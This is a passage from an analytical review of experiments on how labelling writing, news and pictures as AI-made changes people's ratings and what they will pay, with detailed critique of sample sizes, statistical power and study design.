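Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported that naming an AI author made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of poems. In their March 2023 poem experiment, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems by ChatGPT on impermanence, regret or memory, and were told that either "a poet" or ChatGPT had written it. The ChatGPT label lowered ratings of creativity by about 0.19 SD and ratings of quality and enjoyment by about 0.14 SD each. The label explained 0.9% of the variation in creativity ratings and 0.5% for each of the other two. Enjoyment fell mainly for poems in the first person, where a reader might expect a real speaker behind the "I".

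The same three researchers, at the business schools of Pennsylvania (Wharton), Michigan and New York University, then tested whether anything would shrink the penalty. By June 2024 they had run 16 experiments with 27,491 people, all preregistered, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data. Raj, Berg and Seamans published them in 2026 as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. All were label swaps in which each participant read one text. Across the experiments, the AI label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

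The table follows the researchers' *Online Appendix*, which describes every experiment separately.

| What the researchers varied | Readers | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First or third person, in poems | 1,342 | Larger for first-person poems, for enjoyment only |
| Poem or prose; happy, sad or neutral | 2,755 | Appeared for enjoyment only, with no reliable variation |
| First or third person, in prose by GPT-4 | 2,753 | Appeared on all three ratings, with no reliable variation |
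| Human, animal or alien characters | 2,739 | Smaller for stories about aliens, on two of three ratings |
| The same, with robots added | 3,510 | No smaller for aliens; larger for animals on two ratings |
| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | 3,590 | Unchanged |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or reasoning abilities | 1,526 | Unchanged |
| Facts about the author, or a name and gender | 1,799 | Unchanged |
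| A name, gender and picture for the AI | 864 | Larger |
| The same, in two repeat experiments | 909 and 908 | Unchanged |
| Asking separately about good and bad qualities | 423 and 1,280 | Still there; readers' feelings were no more mixed |
| Calling the AI a tool that a person used | 856 | No significant change |
| Naming a person who wrote with AI | 665 | As large as for AI alone |
| Prize-winning stories by people | 1,572 | Still there |

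Two results did not replicate. Readers seemed more forgiving of the AI label on stories about aliens, which would make sense if the penalty comes from doubts that an AI understands people, but the next experiment did not reproduce this. Giving the AI a name and a face seemed to increase the penalty, but two repeat experiments did not find this effect. With this many combinations of story, reader and rating, a few will look significant by chance, so a single experiment that reports a way to remove the penalty deserves some suspicion until someone repeats it.

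In the experiment with prize-winning stories, researchers took five winners of a *Writer's Digest* competition from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and told some readers that an AI model had written them. Appeal fell by 0.393 points, and by 0.390 when the label named a person working with an AI model. Flaws in ChatGPT's prose that the label helped readers notice therefore can't explain these drops.

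So a little AI help lowered ratings of writing as much as full AI authorship did, whereas Horton's participants placed a collaborative painting between the human and AI ones. The difference may come from the medium or from whether participants could compare works. Horton's participants judged two paintings with different labels, which invites a ranking, while each reader of a story saw only one label.

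Whenever Raj and colleagues asked readers how authentic a text seemed, the answers accounted for the penalty for the AI label. Among readers who found a text equally authentic, the label made no significant difference. This fits the idea that readers want contact with a writer's mind. But, as with the ratings of handmade products, people who dislike a text may score it low on everything, including authenticity.

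After the poem experiment, the human label usually named "a participant in a prior study", so readers gave stories credited to ChatGPT lower marks than the same stories credited to an unknown amateur. A professional's name might produce a larger gap. The experiments also don't show whether AI writes well, because both groups read the same words, as Raj told the psychology news site PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

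### Aversion to AI or favour for people

A rating penalty, like a premium, can come from dislike of AI or from favour for people. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline argued for the second explanation in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023). They had professionals and GPT-4 write advertising copy and campaign messages, and readers who did not know the source rated the AI's work higher. Naming a human expert raised the ratings of the expert's work, while naming an AI did not change the ratings of its work. The gap in the AI's favour narrowed but did not reverse.

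Ratings from people who see no label separate the two only roughly, because those people still guess at a maker. If a fraction p of them assume that a person made the work, their average rating is

unlabelled rating = p × (rating with a human label) + (1 − p) × (rating with an AI label)

Suppose a story scores 5.0 with a human label and 4.6 with an AI label. If 90% of unlabelled readers assume a human wrote it, their average score is 4.96. The AI label then seems to lower the score by 0.36 points and the human label to raise it by only 0.04, which looks like aversion to AI. If only 20% assume a human author, the unlabelled average is 4.68, and the same preferences look like favouritism towards humans.

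In Horton's second experiment, unlabelled pictures scored well above AI-labelled ones on skill and expense, and the pilot had shown that most people took the pictures for human work. A high p would produce this result whatever people feel about AI. Zhang and Gosline's result is more likely to have arisen because the human label also indicated an expert, which the average reader of an unlabelled advertisement would not have assumed. If so, part of the favouritism is a preference for professionals. A low p would produce the same result, but most readers in 2023 probably did not assume that a machine had written an advertisement.

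Neef's finding does not depend on what people assume about unlabelled work, because everyone in that experiment saw a label. The human-labelled pictures gained from being next to AI-labelled ones, as they did in Horton's experiments. This is the best evidence for favouritism towards human work. Most of the writing experiments had no unlabelled group, so they cannot separate this favouritism from aversion to AI work.

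As long as most people assume that a person made what they see, a rule requiring AI labels hurts AI sellers a good deal but does little for human sellers. As more unlabelled work comes from AI and people come to expect it, p will fall, and human artists will have more to gain from proving they made their work, even if the gap between the two labels stays the same.

### From ratings to payments

Ratings can't be converted directly into prices. The 6.2% average rating penalty for writing might correspond to a 6.2% lower price, but it could as easily correspond to no change or a much larger drop. Abel and Johnson's readers paid about the same for a story they had rated lower, but their experiment was too small to detect a 6.2% drop in the average offer, which would be only about a penny.

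Questions about worth come closer to measuring payment, but they are often about what other people would pay. A person who says that an AI painting would be worth little money may be correctly predicting what others would pay, yet be happy to buy it herself. One of Horton's questions was about what the gallery should charge. The other was about what participants would pay "assuming that you wanted this painting", but a label might mainly change whether they want it. Participants did not have to pay anything in either case.

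Average ratings also don't show whether a label affects the people who would buy. Suppose ten people rate a print, and only two would ever pay for it. If an AI label lowers the other eight people's ratings by a point each, the average falls by 0.8 and the seller loses nothing. If it lowers only the two buyers' ratings by a point each, the average falls by 0.2 and the seller may lose every sale. The people in Neef's study were choosing among pictures they had no particular reason to want, so the group probably included few buyers.

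One of the sixteen writing experiments put money at stake. Its 864 readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label made no significant difference to whether they did. But the label also did not significantly lower the text's appeal, except when the AI had a name and a face. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that readers who rate AI writing lower still pay the same for it.

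## What people say they would pay, and what they paid for a short story

Most people say they would pay more for human work when the question is hypothetical. When Abel and Johnson asked readers to price the end of a story under rules that could make them pay, an AI label made no measurable difference to the prices they gave. Whether the two results conflict depends on what people thought they were buying and on how small a difference the story experiment could have detected.

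### Prices that cost nothing

Researchers in Bangladesh ran the *Struggle Premium* survey with 70 people, 50 of them students. Participants imagined two similar works, one made by a person with visible effort and one by an AI with no visible process. Asked whether they would pay more for the human one, 72.9% said yes. Their answers don't show how much more they would pay, or whether they would do so because of the effort, the human maker or both.

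The researchers also write that signs of effort, such as a video of the process, improved people's view of AI works. They give no figures for this, and their questionnaire has no question that compares an AI work with and without such signs. Participants also chose between the two imagined works on a five-step scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI", and the average answer was 1.73. The researchers call this a weak preference for human work, but it seems to be a strong one, assuming they numbered the steps in the order they printed them.

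For her master's thesis, summarised by Rotterdam School of Management (2024), Merel Meijer showed 248 people a picture she had made with the image generator DALL·E and asked what they would pay for it. One group saw an AI label and the other was told nothing about the maker, so the comparison is with whatever the second group assumed. The people who saw the label named significantly lower prices, but about half of them still said they would pay more than €200, and about a fifth said more than €500. It is hard to believe that so many people would really pay €200 for a picture that DALL·E can make in seconds, so the study is a poor guide to the size of the label's effect. It also tested only one picture.

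In June 2026 East Carolina University announced that people in a study had judged human-made art more valuable and more complex than AI art, although both kinds moved them about equally. The announcement, *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art*, gives no sample size, prices or method. If participants didn't know who had made each work, the result would not show whether people value art more when told a human made it.

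Researchers can also estimate hypothetical prices indirectly, by having people choose between products many times. For *Generative AI and Artists*, 200 people imagined shopping for a T-shirt. They saw 15 sets of designs priced from $9.99 to $19.99 and picked the one they would buy, if any, from each set. The researchers estimated how much each feature added to a shirt's appeal and how much each extra dollar took away. The style of the Czech artist Alphonse Mucha added 1.16 points and each dollar removed a little over 0.15, so his style was worth $7.52. The estimate for Frida Kahlo's style was −$2.71, but it was too uncertain to show that her style put buyers off.

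An AI made every image in that study, so it can't show whether people pay more for human work. A second experiment, with 168 people and wall art, is more relevant because it tested whether buyers want to help artists earn a living. The researchers varied the artist's payment separately from the picture. People were more willing to buy when the artist received a percentage of each sale than when the artist received nothing, while a flat fee made no clear difference. This suggests that some buyers care where their money goes, although the participants didn't spend any money in the experiment.

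### The second half of a story

Abel and Johnson ran their experiment in December 2024 with 654 Americans, who each earned $2.50 for about twelve minutes. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, who had agreed to the use of his name, according to their *Pre-analysis Plan*. Half were then told that ChatGPT had written the story and saw a picture of a robot at a laptop. The other half saw a picture of a person at a typewriter. Both groups read the same GPT-4 story, about a professor who is struggling to finish his novel when a student admits to using AI for her ideas.

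The story broke off as the professor began to answer her. Participants then named the most they would give to read the ending, both in cents from a 50-cent bonus and in minutes, up to six, spent typing out a text. Under the random-price method, a draw would decide which currency counted and what the price was. The draw selected one minute of typing. The 542 people who had offered at least that much read the ending and did the typing, and everyone kept the full bonus. The rules still gave participants a reason to make honest money offers, because they made them before they knew the result.

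After naming their prices, participants scored seven statements about the story from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Average with human label | Change with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator sounds authentic | 6.88 | −0.79 |
| It deserves to appear in a top literary journal | 4.58 | −0.78 |
| The writing is atmospheric | 6.76 | −0.65 |
| The idea is creative and original | 6.21 | −0.46 |
| The characters' struggles are interesting | 6.18 | −0.37 |
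| The writing is predictable | 4.51 | +0.30 |
| The characters are nuanced and complex | 4.85 | −0.24 |

The last three changes were not significant at the 5% level. Combined into one index, the ratings were 0.28 SD lower with the AI label, but people's behavior differed much less.

| Measure | Average with human label | Change with AI label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents | −2.8 to +2.3 |
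| Typing offered | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes | −0.29 to +0.21 |
| Time spent reading the first half | 162 seconds | −4 seconds | −17 to +9 |
| Remembered who said a certain line | 86% | −6 points | −12 to −0.2 |

The difference in money had a p-value of 0.86, so if the label had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear 86% of the time. Only the memory question, a secondary measure, showed a significant difference, and it only just passed the threshold. Readers of the AI-labelled story may therefore have read less carefully, although they spent about as long on the page.

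Abel and Johnson worried that readers might pay the same for an AI story and then enjoy it less. Because the rules fixed only how long people had to type, they expected dissatisfied readers to put less effort into the typing. Readers of the AI-labelled story typed more, by about 3 words on an average of 19, but this depended on a few people with very high counts. When the researchers replaced the most extreme 5% of counts with less extreme values, the gap shrank to 1.7 words, which chance could easily produce. The typing therefore gives no sign of dissatisfaction, and little reason to think that the AI label made people work harder.

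### Could the experiment have detected a penny?

In The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), an article in the student newspaper of the college where both researchers teach, Abel says it surprised him to find no difference in price when the assessments differed so much. The surprise depends on how much a lower rating ought to lower the price. Abel and Johnson's own data give an estimate: readers who rated the story one SD higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect on ratings carried over into prices at the same rate, we should expect

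fall in price = 0.28 SD × 4.8 cents per SD ≈ 1.3 cents

The confidence interval for the price difference runs from a fall of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3 cents, which includes both zero and the predicted fall of 1.3 cents. With a standard error of 1.3 cents, an experiment of this size would give a statistically significant result less than one time in five if the true fall were 1.3 cents. Raising that to four times in five would take about 4,800 readers.

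Combining people's offers in money and in minutes makes the estimate only a little more precise, because the two had a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the two effects gives a fall of 0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.11. That interval includes the predicted fall in price of 0.08 SD.

The experiment shows that the AI label lowered offers for this story by no more than about 15%. A fall of 7%, which is what we would expect from the ratings, remains quite possible and would matter to a novelist with thin margins. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people mark down AI writing in their ratings but not in their offers.

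The figure of 4.8 cents is only a rough guide. It compares different readers, and generous people may both score stories highly and offer more, in which case changing one reader's opinion would move her price by less. But a few questions measure a reader's opinion imprecisely, which makes the link look weaker than it is. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, 117 people rated answers from four AI models and bid for access to them. How attractive they found an answer had no significant relation to their bids, which fits poorly with economists' usual assumption that people pay more for what they like better, though a study this small could have missed a modest relation.

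The rating penalty may not be reliable either. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how readers rated the creativity, originality or enjoyment of short fiction, or on whether they would recommend it. Readers still guessed that the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write, typically about 148 minutes. If a label no longer lowers ratings, any effect it has on price must come from something the ratings don't measure.

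### Readers who said they would pay more

After participants had priced and rated the story, Abel and Johnson asked them whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written it. Most (61.9%) said no, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Those who would pay more for human writing could give several reasons. Of this group, 81.1% said it was more meaningful, 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods, and 32.5% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI.

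Among these readers, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 SD, but readers who saw that label offered about as much as those who saw Brown's name. *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (Abel and Johnson 2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that many people seem unwilling to back their beliefs with money.

That seems too harsh. The group contains only about 240 people, so the standard error of its price difference is about 2.1 cents, and the data could not rule out a fall of 4 cents on an 18-cent offer. The ratings predict a fall of 2.4 cents. People were also grouped by an answer they gave after seeing a label, and the label may have influenced who was in the group.

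The question also asked each reader to compare two authors, but in the experiment she made an offer for one story with one label. Neef and colleagues found a larger gap in intention to buy pictures when people saw both labels than when they saw only one. A reader could sincerely prefer the human story when choosing between two and still offer 18 cents for either when she saw it alone.

Nor could readers act on their concern for writers' livelihoods, because the rules did not pass any of their money on to Brown.

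### Eighteen cents, in private, halfway through

People may not think hard about such small sums. The average offers of 18 cents and 2.34 minutes imply that participants valued their time at about 8 cents a minute, while the study was paying them about 21 cents a minute. Many of them can't have weighed money against time very carefully. They also answered by moving a slider that started at a preset value, which may have pulled both groups towards the same number. Nobody could offer more than 50 cents, so the experiment could not show whether any reader would have paid a dollar for Brown's ending.

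The timing probably matters more. Someone who has read half a story already knows how well the author writes and wants to know what happens, so the label adds little information about quality. A shopper choosing a novel has only the cover, the description and the author's name to go on. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this and point to the time participants spent reading the first half, which participants could control from the start. But the participants were being paid to read, and being willing to keep reading as paid work is different from choosing a book.

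Participants also made their offers in private, so the experiment does not measure any premium of the kind Veblen described, which people pay partly so that others will see them spend.

Using Brown's name could have raised or lowered the measured premium. Readers who saw the story credited to him thought they were getting the work of an acclaimed professional, which might raise their offers by more than human authorship alone would. That makes the near-zero premium over ChatGPT more striking. But readers who saw the AI label had read the same biography and knew that the story was meant to represent his work, so his reputation may have raised their offers too. The story's subject may also have raised offers for the AI version, since readers might be curious about how an AI thinks a novelist should feel about AI. Fewer than 1% of participants said that curiosity about AI would make them pay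 more, so this effect was probably small.

### Books nobody has opened

Manewitsch and Kalb, in *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, studied the decision that the story experiment left out. In February 2025 they showed American adults a mock online shop page for a book in each person's favorite genre, such as romance or personal finance. The page had a cover, a short teaser and details such as the page count, all generated by an AI tool. Only the stated author varied, and it was either a fictitious person or an AI whose book a person had published.

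| What people answered | AI author | Human author | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in reading it (1 to 7) | 2.84 | 3.78 | 0.55 SD |
| Price they expected it to have | $16.56 | $19.51 | 0.27 SD |
| Price they would pay | $14.13 | $19.76 | 0.37 SD |

These 1,101 people said they would pay 28% less for the AI book, well above the largest gap consistent with Abel and Johnson's data, 15%. People usually overstate hypothetical prices by about 21%, but overstating both prices by the same percentage would leave the gap at 28%. Overstatement could explain the difference between the studies only if people overstated more for human books than for AI books, which is plausible.

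The other likely explanation is that participants hadn't read any of the book and had to guess its quality. They expected a quality of 5.19 out of 7 from the human book and 4.03 from the AI one, and they rated the author's effort at 5.29 and 3.30. When Manewitsch and Kalb adjusted for perceived effort, the gap reversed, and people would pay $4.15 more for an AI book that seemed to have taken as much work as a human one. Such adjustments are fragile, as with the handmade products, but the result suggests that much of the $5.63 price gap reflects guesses about the product.

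Some of the gap also comes from the researchers' decision to exclude 232 people who failed a check on the book's authorship. In a real shop, some customers don't notice who wrote a book, so the average effect of the label would be smaller. The price gap was also smaller among the quarter of participants who viewed AI most favourably, at $1.79, compared with $5.50 for the whole sample after adjusting for which book they saw.

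In *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, Manewitsch, Kalb and Kaiser also showed participants a second book, with the other kind of author, and had them choose between the two at the same price. Participants preferred the human-written one. Real shops may seldom offer that choice, because AI books are so much cheaper to produce. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) makes this point about a blind comparison in which readers preferred the AI's writing to expert human writers'. Buyers who know that an AI wrote a book may still take it if it costs much less.

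Nobody seems to have run an experiment that sells unopened books for real money, with truthful labels and different prices. Such an experiment would show how much of the 28% remains when people have to pay. Apart from the haiku that economists put on mugs for auction, the closest evidence on writing with real money at stake comes from one experiment by Raj and colleagues, which is no more precise than the story experiment.

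### Paying for news

For news, too, being told that AI wrote the articles can lower trust without clearly lowering willingness to pay, even when both are hypothetical. Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, described two new online outlets to 1,261 Germans in October 2023, one covering politics and the other entertainment. Half of the participants read that trained journalists wrote the articles, and half read that generative AI did. On 7-point scales, participants trusted the AI outlets less, by 0.36 SD, and were less willing to put up with advertisements from them, by 0.27 SD. They were only 0.08 SD less likely to say they would pay for a subscription or single articles, which was not significant (p = 0.146).

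This may be because few people wanted to pay at all. The average likelihood of paying was 2.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so the AI label had little room to lower it. The data are still consistent with a fall of about 0.3 points. An outlet funded by advertising would notice the label's effect sooner than one funded by a small group of subscribers, unless those subscribers are the readers who care most about who writes the news. An experiment on the general public can't show whether they are.

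In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured newsletter sign-ups rather than opinions. They showed 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, with either a news agency's photograph or a near-identical AI picture, each with or without a label. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter. Sign-ups were 36.5% for the unlabelled photograph and between 37.0% and 39.3% for the other three versions. With about 700 people per version, the study could have missed differences of up to about 5 points. It is weak evidence about paying for AI-written news because the newsletter was free and the label concerned the picture, not the text.

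Their data suggest that a label can have so little effect because many people don't believe it. An AI had made the real photograph, according to 47.2% of people who saw it without a credit and 42.9% when the agency's credit appeared below it. People who believed the picture was AI-made signed up less often, by about 10 percentage points, whatever its true origin. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and asked about them only after the sign-up decision. People who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

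The wording of a label might also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports a small experiment that recorded whether readers chose to subscribe to a news outlet. The subscription rate was about the same with a one-line note about AI use as with no note. It was lowest with a detailed account of how the AI had helped, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). A larger trial, also registered as *AI in the Newsroom*, is under way with a regional newspaper. Researchers are randomly assigning readers to articles by journalists, by AI or by both, all based on the same scientific sources. They will measure clicks and what readers do after clicking, and the trial is due to end in August 2027.

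The clearest evidence on what readers actually spend on news comes from a field experiment with subscribers to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports that readers who were shown how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones trusted news less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by 0.1 SD. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% straight afterwards, and five months later 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, which cut the cancellation rate by about a third. The experiment did not measure a human premium, because it put no author labels on articles, but it shows ratings and payments moving in opposite directions among real customers. Campante and colleagues' explanation is that readers who expect more fakes elsewhere have more reason to keep paying for a source they consider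 relatively reliable, even if they trust it a little less than before.

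## Auctions of pictures and poems matched for appeal

Abel and Johnson found no difference in what people paid for the ending of one short story, but half of their readers were misled about who wrote it. Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matt Walker, economists at Newcastle University, auctioned twenty different pictures with true labels to students who had to pay for what they won, and they found no human premium either. The abstract of their paper, *No Silver Lining*, printed in Newcastle University's *Economics Research Seminar* (2025), concludes from this that workers whom AI can replace have bleak prospects.

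The abstract does not report average bids, test statistics or the final number of participants. How much the result can show depends on the design, which the researchers filed in September 2024 as *Valuing AI Art*. Because the labels had to be true, the same picture could not be sold as both human-made and AI-made, so the researchers first had to find pictures that differed in little besides origin.

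### From two hundred pictures to ten pairs

The researchers started with 100 human-made pictures from rawpixel, a website of free images. All were unsigned and in the public domain, and the researchers recognised none of them as famous. They made another 100 with the image generator Midjourney. For some, the chatbot Claude described an imaginary artwork and Midjourney drew it. For the others, Midjourney described a real human artwork, then drew a new picture from that description in the original's style. This second method makes the AI pictures harder to tell apart from the human ones.

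British students online then each estimated, for 50 of the pictures, the chance that a person had made them, and the researchers kept the pictures whose average did not differ significantly from 50%. *Valuing AI Art*, the plan for a 2026 follow-up, reports that the answers averaged 55.85%, with a standard deviation of 28.89. With the planned 125 answers per picture, a picture would pass if its average fell between about 45% and 55%, so the typical picture looked slightly too human to pass. If hardly any pictures came near 50%, the 2024 plan allowed the researchers to compare them with the overall average instead.

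A picture can pass even if people have some ability to detect its origin. If people really put the chance for some picture at 56%, it would still pass by luck more than a third of the time. Students also did a little better than guessing on the full set of pictures. Their answers were off by 43.5 points on average, compared with 50 points for always answering 50%.

The filter still helps considerably. With the unfiltered pictures in the Astral Codex Ten test, comparing labelled and unlabelled groups would measure 79% of the true premium. With filtered pictures, it would measure about 90%, even if every human picture averaged 55% and every AI picture 45%.

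A second group of students chose the most they would pay for an A5 print of each surviving picture, from a list of prices from £0 to £15 in £1 steps. The researchers then used the average for each picture to pair human and AI pictures by price. If the human pictures' averages ran from £2.00 to £6.50, for example, they would look for human pictures near £2.00, £2.50, £3.00 and so on, and then for the AI pictures closest to them in price.

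Pairing pictures by average price leaves a small bias. Suppose the AI pictures in the pool are worth 40p more on average than the human ones. An AI picture that matches a human one at £4.00 has then probably received low answers by chance, so its true average is somewhat higher. If people's prices for one picture have an SD of £2.33 and the pictures' true averages have an SD of 50p, the ten AI pictures would be worth about 6p more on average than their partners. The analysis could adjust for some of this bias with a third group's ratings of how the pictures look.

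### Sixty students to a group

The laboratory plan had four groups of 60 Newcastle students. Two groups bid on the human pictures and two on the AI pictures. Only one group in each pair was told whether a human or an AI had made the pictures.

Students bid in fixed groups of four in ten second-price auctions, one for each picture, and could inspect the actual print before bidding. The researchers explained why bidding their true value was the best strategy, and everyone did a practice exercise with feedback. Each student had a budget, planned at around £10 to £15. Nobody learned the outcome of any auction until the end, when a random draw picked the one that counted.

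The researchers predicted that an AI label would lower bids, that a human label would raise them, and that people would bid more for labelled human prints than for labelled AI prints. Their result went against these predictions, so they are unlikely to have steered the analysis towards it.

The sample is the weak point. The table compares the precision of the planned laboratory auctions with that of the larger online auctions that followed. It uses the SD of the students' bids in the two labelled groups, which was £2.33.

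| Comparison | People per group | Standard error | Difference it would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: human label against AI label | 60 | 43p | £1.20 |
| Laboratory: disclosed gap minus blind gap | 60 | 60p | £1.69 |
| Online: human label against AI label, for one type of good | 252 | 21p | 58p |

If the researchers recruited the 240 students they planned for, and the two labelled groups bid the same on average, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a premium of about −84p to +84p. With that sample, a true premium of 58p would have gone undetected more than 70% of the time. On a small print, 58p could be a tenth of the price or more. The auctions are good evidence that students would not pay a large premium for these prints, but they do not rule out a premium that an artist would notice. They also do not support a bleak forecast for workers in general.

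The uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests. According to its registration, *Valuing AI Art* assigned students to groups in whole sessions of 20, with three sessions per group, but the planned tests treat every student as independent. If one session fell at the end of the month, when students are short of money, all 20 bids would drop together. If such differences between sessions made up 5% of the variation in bids, the standard error would rise from 43p to 59p.

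Laboratory bidders who saw no labels were told nothing about AI, and many of them probably assumed the prints were human work. As with unlabelled ratings, this would make an AI label seem to matter more than a human one. It does not bias the premium, because the assumption raises unlabelled bids for both kinds of picture and cancels out in the subtraction.

### An average of zero

The abstract also reports that demand for AI pictures varied with bidders' attitudes to AI. Lane and his colleagues infer that human workers may do better in countries where more people dislike AI. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the students answered the questions about attitudes after the auctions, so the labels they had seen may have influenced their answers.

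If the pattern is real, however, bidders may care who made a work even when the average premium is zero. Suppose everyone values a print at £4, but half of all bidders would pay 50p more if a person made it and 50p less if an AI did, and the other half feel the opposite. Bids then average £4 under either label. Neither planned test would detect a difference, because the t-test compares averages, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole spread of bids, and the bids under both labels would be the same mixture of £4.50 and £3.50.

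Sellers would notice, though. In a set of four bidders, the chance that at least two favour a given label is 11 in 16, and the price is then £4.50. Otherwise it is £3.50. The average price for both human and AI prints is therefore about £4.19, which is 19p more than a print would fetch if nobody knew or cared who made it. A human artist who can find the buyers who care might do well even if the average buyer doesn't care.

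### Haikus on mugs

Timo Heinrich, of Hamburg University of Technology, joined the three Newcastle economists for a follow-up with two kinds of goods. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining* (2026) announced the working paper on 23 July 2026 without giving its results, including the size of any premium. The June 2026 plan describes auctions of A5 prints and of mugs printed with a haiku.

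The registration of *Valuing AI Art* describes a plan to recruit bidders from the general public instead of a student pool. A survey company would supply British adults who represent the country by age, gender and region, as in the pre-tests. They would bid online after seeing an image of each item, without handling it. Each person would have £12 and take part in ten second-price auctions for one kind of good. The researchers would sort people into sets of four only after everyone had bid. They would randomly assign each person to a label separately, which removes the problem of shared sessions.

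The researchers gathered new pictures and poems. The human pictures come from art students, the archives of Newcastle University's library and the Kunsthalle Bremen, a German art museum. The human haikus come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Claude wrote the AI haikus, some from scratch and some in imitation of the human ones.

The follow-up is also stricter about whether people can spot AI work. Someone who earns the same whatever she answers may not look very hard, and a picture that passes with inattentive judges may not pass with attentive ones. Part of the first group of judges can therefore win a 75p bonus. If a judge states a probability p that a picture is AI-made, she wins the bonus with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if it is, and 1 − p² if it is not. When her real belief is q, her overall chance of winning is

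chance of the bonus = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is what she loses by misreporting, so she does best by stating p = q. The loss is small, as with the random-price method. A judge who believes 70% but answers 50% lowers her chance of winning by four percentage points, worth 3 pence. If the judges with a bonus make significantly smaller errors than those without, the researchers use the bonus for all the remaining judges of pictures.

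They offer judges no bonus for the haikus, because the human ones are in the public domain and a judge could presumably look them up to win the money. If the bonus turns out to matter for pictures, they work out how strict the test without a bonus must be to keep and reject nearly the same pictures as the test with one, then apply that standard to the poems.

The plan is to have 252 bidders for each combination of good and label, about 1,000 people in all, and the prediction is that bids will be lower for AI work with both goods. If the public's bids have the same SD as the students', the auctions would have an 80% chance of detecting a 58p premium for human work. A larger or smaller SD would change the detectable premium in proportion. The premium on the mugs might be smaller than 58p, because part of each bid is for the mug itself. If someone bids £5 for a haiku mug and £4 of that is for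 the mug, a label that cut the value of the poem by a quarter would lower the bid by 25p.

Every bidder in the follow-up sees a label. The laboratory study also had unlabelled groups, which let the researchers check whether the matching worked. Dropping them was probably a good choice, because splitting the 504 bidders for each good into four groups instead of two would double the standard error of the premium, from 21p to 42p, while imperfect pairing would bias the premium by only about 6p. But the bias could be larger if the pre-tests measured the bidders' tastes inaccurately, and the researchers could not detect this from the auctions without unlabelled groups.

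### Commissioned drawings against Stable Diffusion

Matching removes any advantage in appeal that AI works have, and that advantage can be large enough to affect what people pay. *The Creativity of AI* (Prisse, 2026) did not match its pictures for appeal. Prisse commissioned original works from artists in three styles: charcoal drawings of animals, minimalist company logos and watercolour landscapes. Stable Diffusion then generated pictures from prompts based on the commissioned works. Participants rated the creativity of both kinds of picture from 0 to 10 and bid for them in an auction.

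People rated the AI pictures as more creative, and the AI landscapes drew higher bids than the human ones. Prisse reports no such advantage in bids for the animals or the logos. That may be because people buy landscapes to hang on a wall, but few have a use for a fictional company's logo. The details, composition and use of colour made the AI pictures seem creative. Visible errors did not count against them and may even have helped.

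In summarising the experiment, Prisse does not state whether bidders knew which pictures came from AI. If they did not, the higher bids show that they valued the AI landscapes more without knowing the source, and a human premium could still exist. If they did, any human premium for landscapes was too small to offset the greater appeal of the AI versions. Either way, the landscape painter would have lost sales to a system working from the painter's own picture.

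### Who and what the matched works leave out

Conlon and Schwardmann sold computer games without matching them first and also found that disclosure did not change what people would pay, so matching is not the only explanation for the missing premium in the laboratory. But the matched works are an unusual selection in several ways that could make a premium smaller.

The human pictures in the laboratory study were unsigned, their copyright had lapsed or been given up by their makers, and the researchers had screened out famous ones. Bidders therefore had little reason to pay more to help a living artist or to own something by a particular person. The follow-up includes works by living art students, but the students had to let the researchers resell their pictures, and the plan contains nothing about giving them a share of the bids. A small print of a freely available image also lacks the exclusivity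 that added 44% to the price of human prints in Imas's experiment. A gallery selling the only copy of a named painter's work would offer several things that these auctions removed.

A screening test that keeps only works with an even split of guesses about their origin will also tend to discard the ones people like most and least, because people tend to think that a human made the works they like. *Beauty Is Human* describes an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people classified 60 images as computer-generated or man-made and rated how attractive they were. They gave lower ratings to the images they classified as computer-generated, whichever task they did first. In another experiment, people gave lower scores to haikus that they felt an AI had written.

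This could considerably affect which haikus are selected. In the experiment with ten poems, each extra point of quality on a 7-point scale raised the chance that a reader judged the poem human by 11.5 percentage points. With the 184 answers planned for each haiku in the follow-up, a haiku passes only if its average is within about four percentage points of 50%. If the link between quality and being judged human is as strong for haikus, one rated a point better than the rest, but otherwise no more human-looking, would probably fail. The link might be weaker here, because the filter averages many people's percentages instead of using one reader's verdict.

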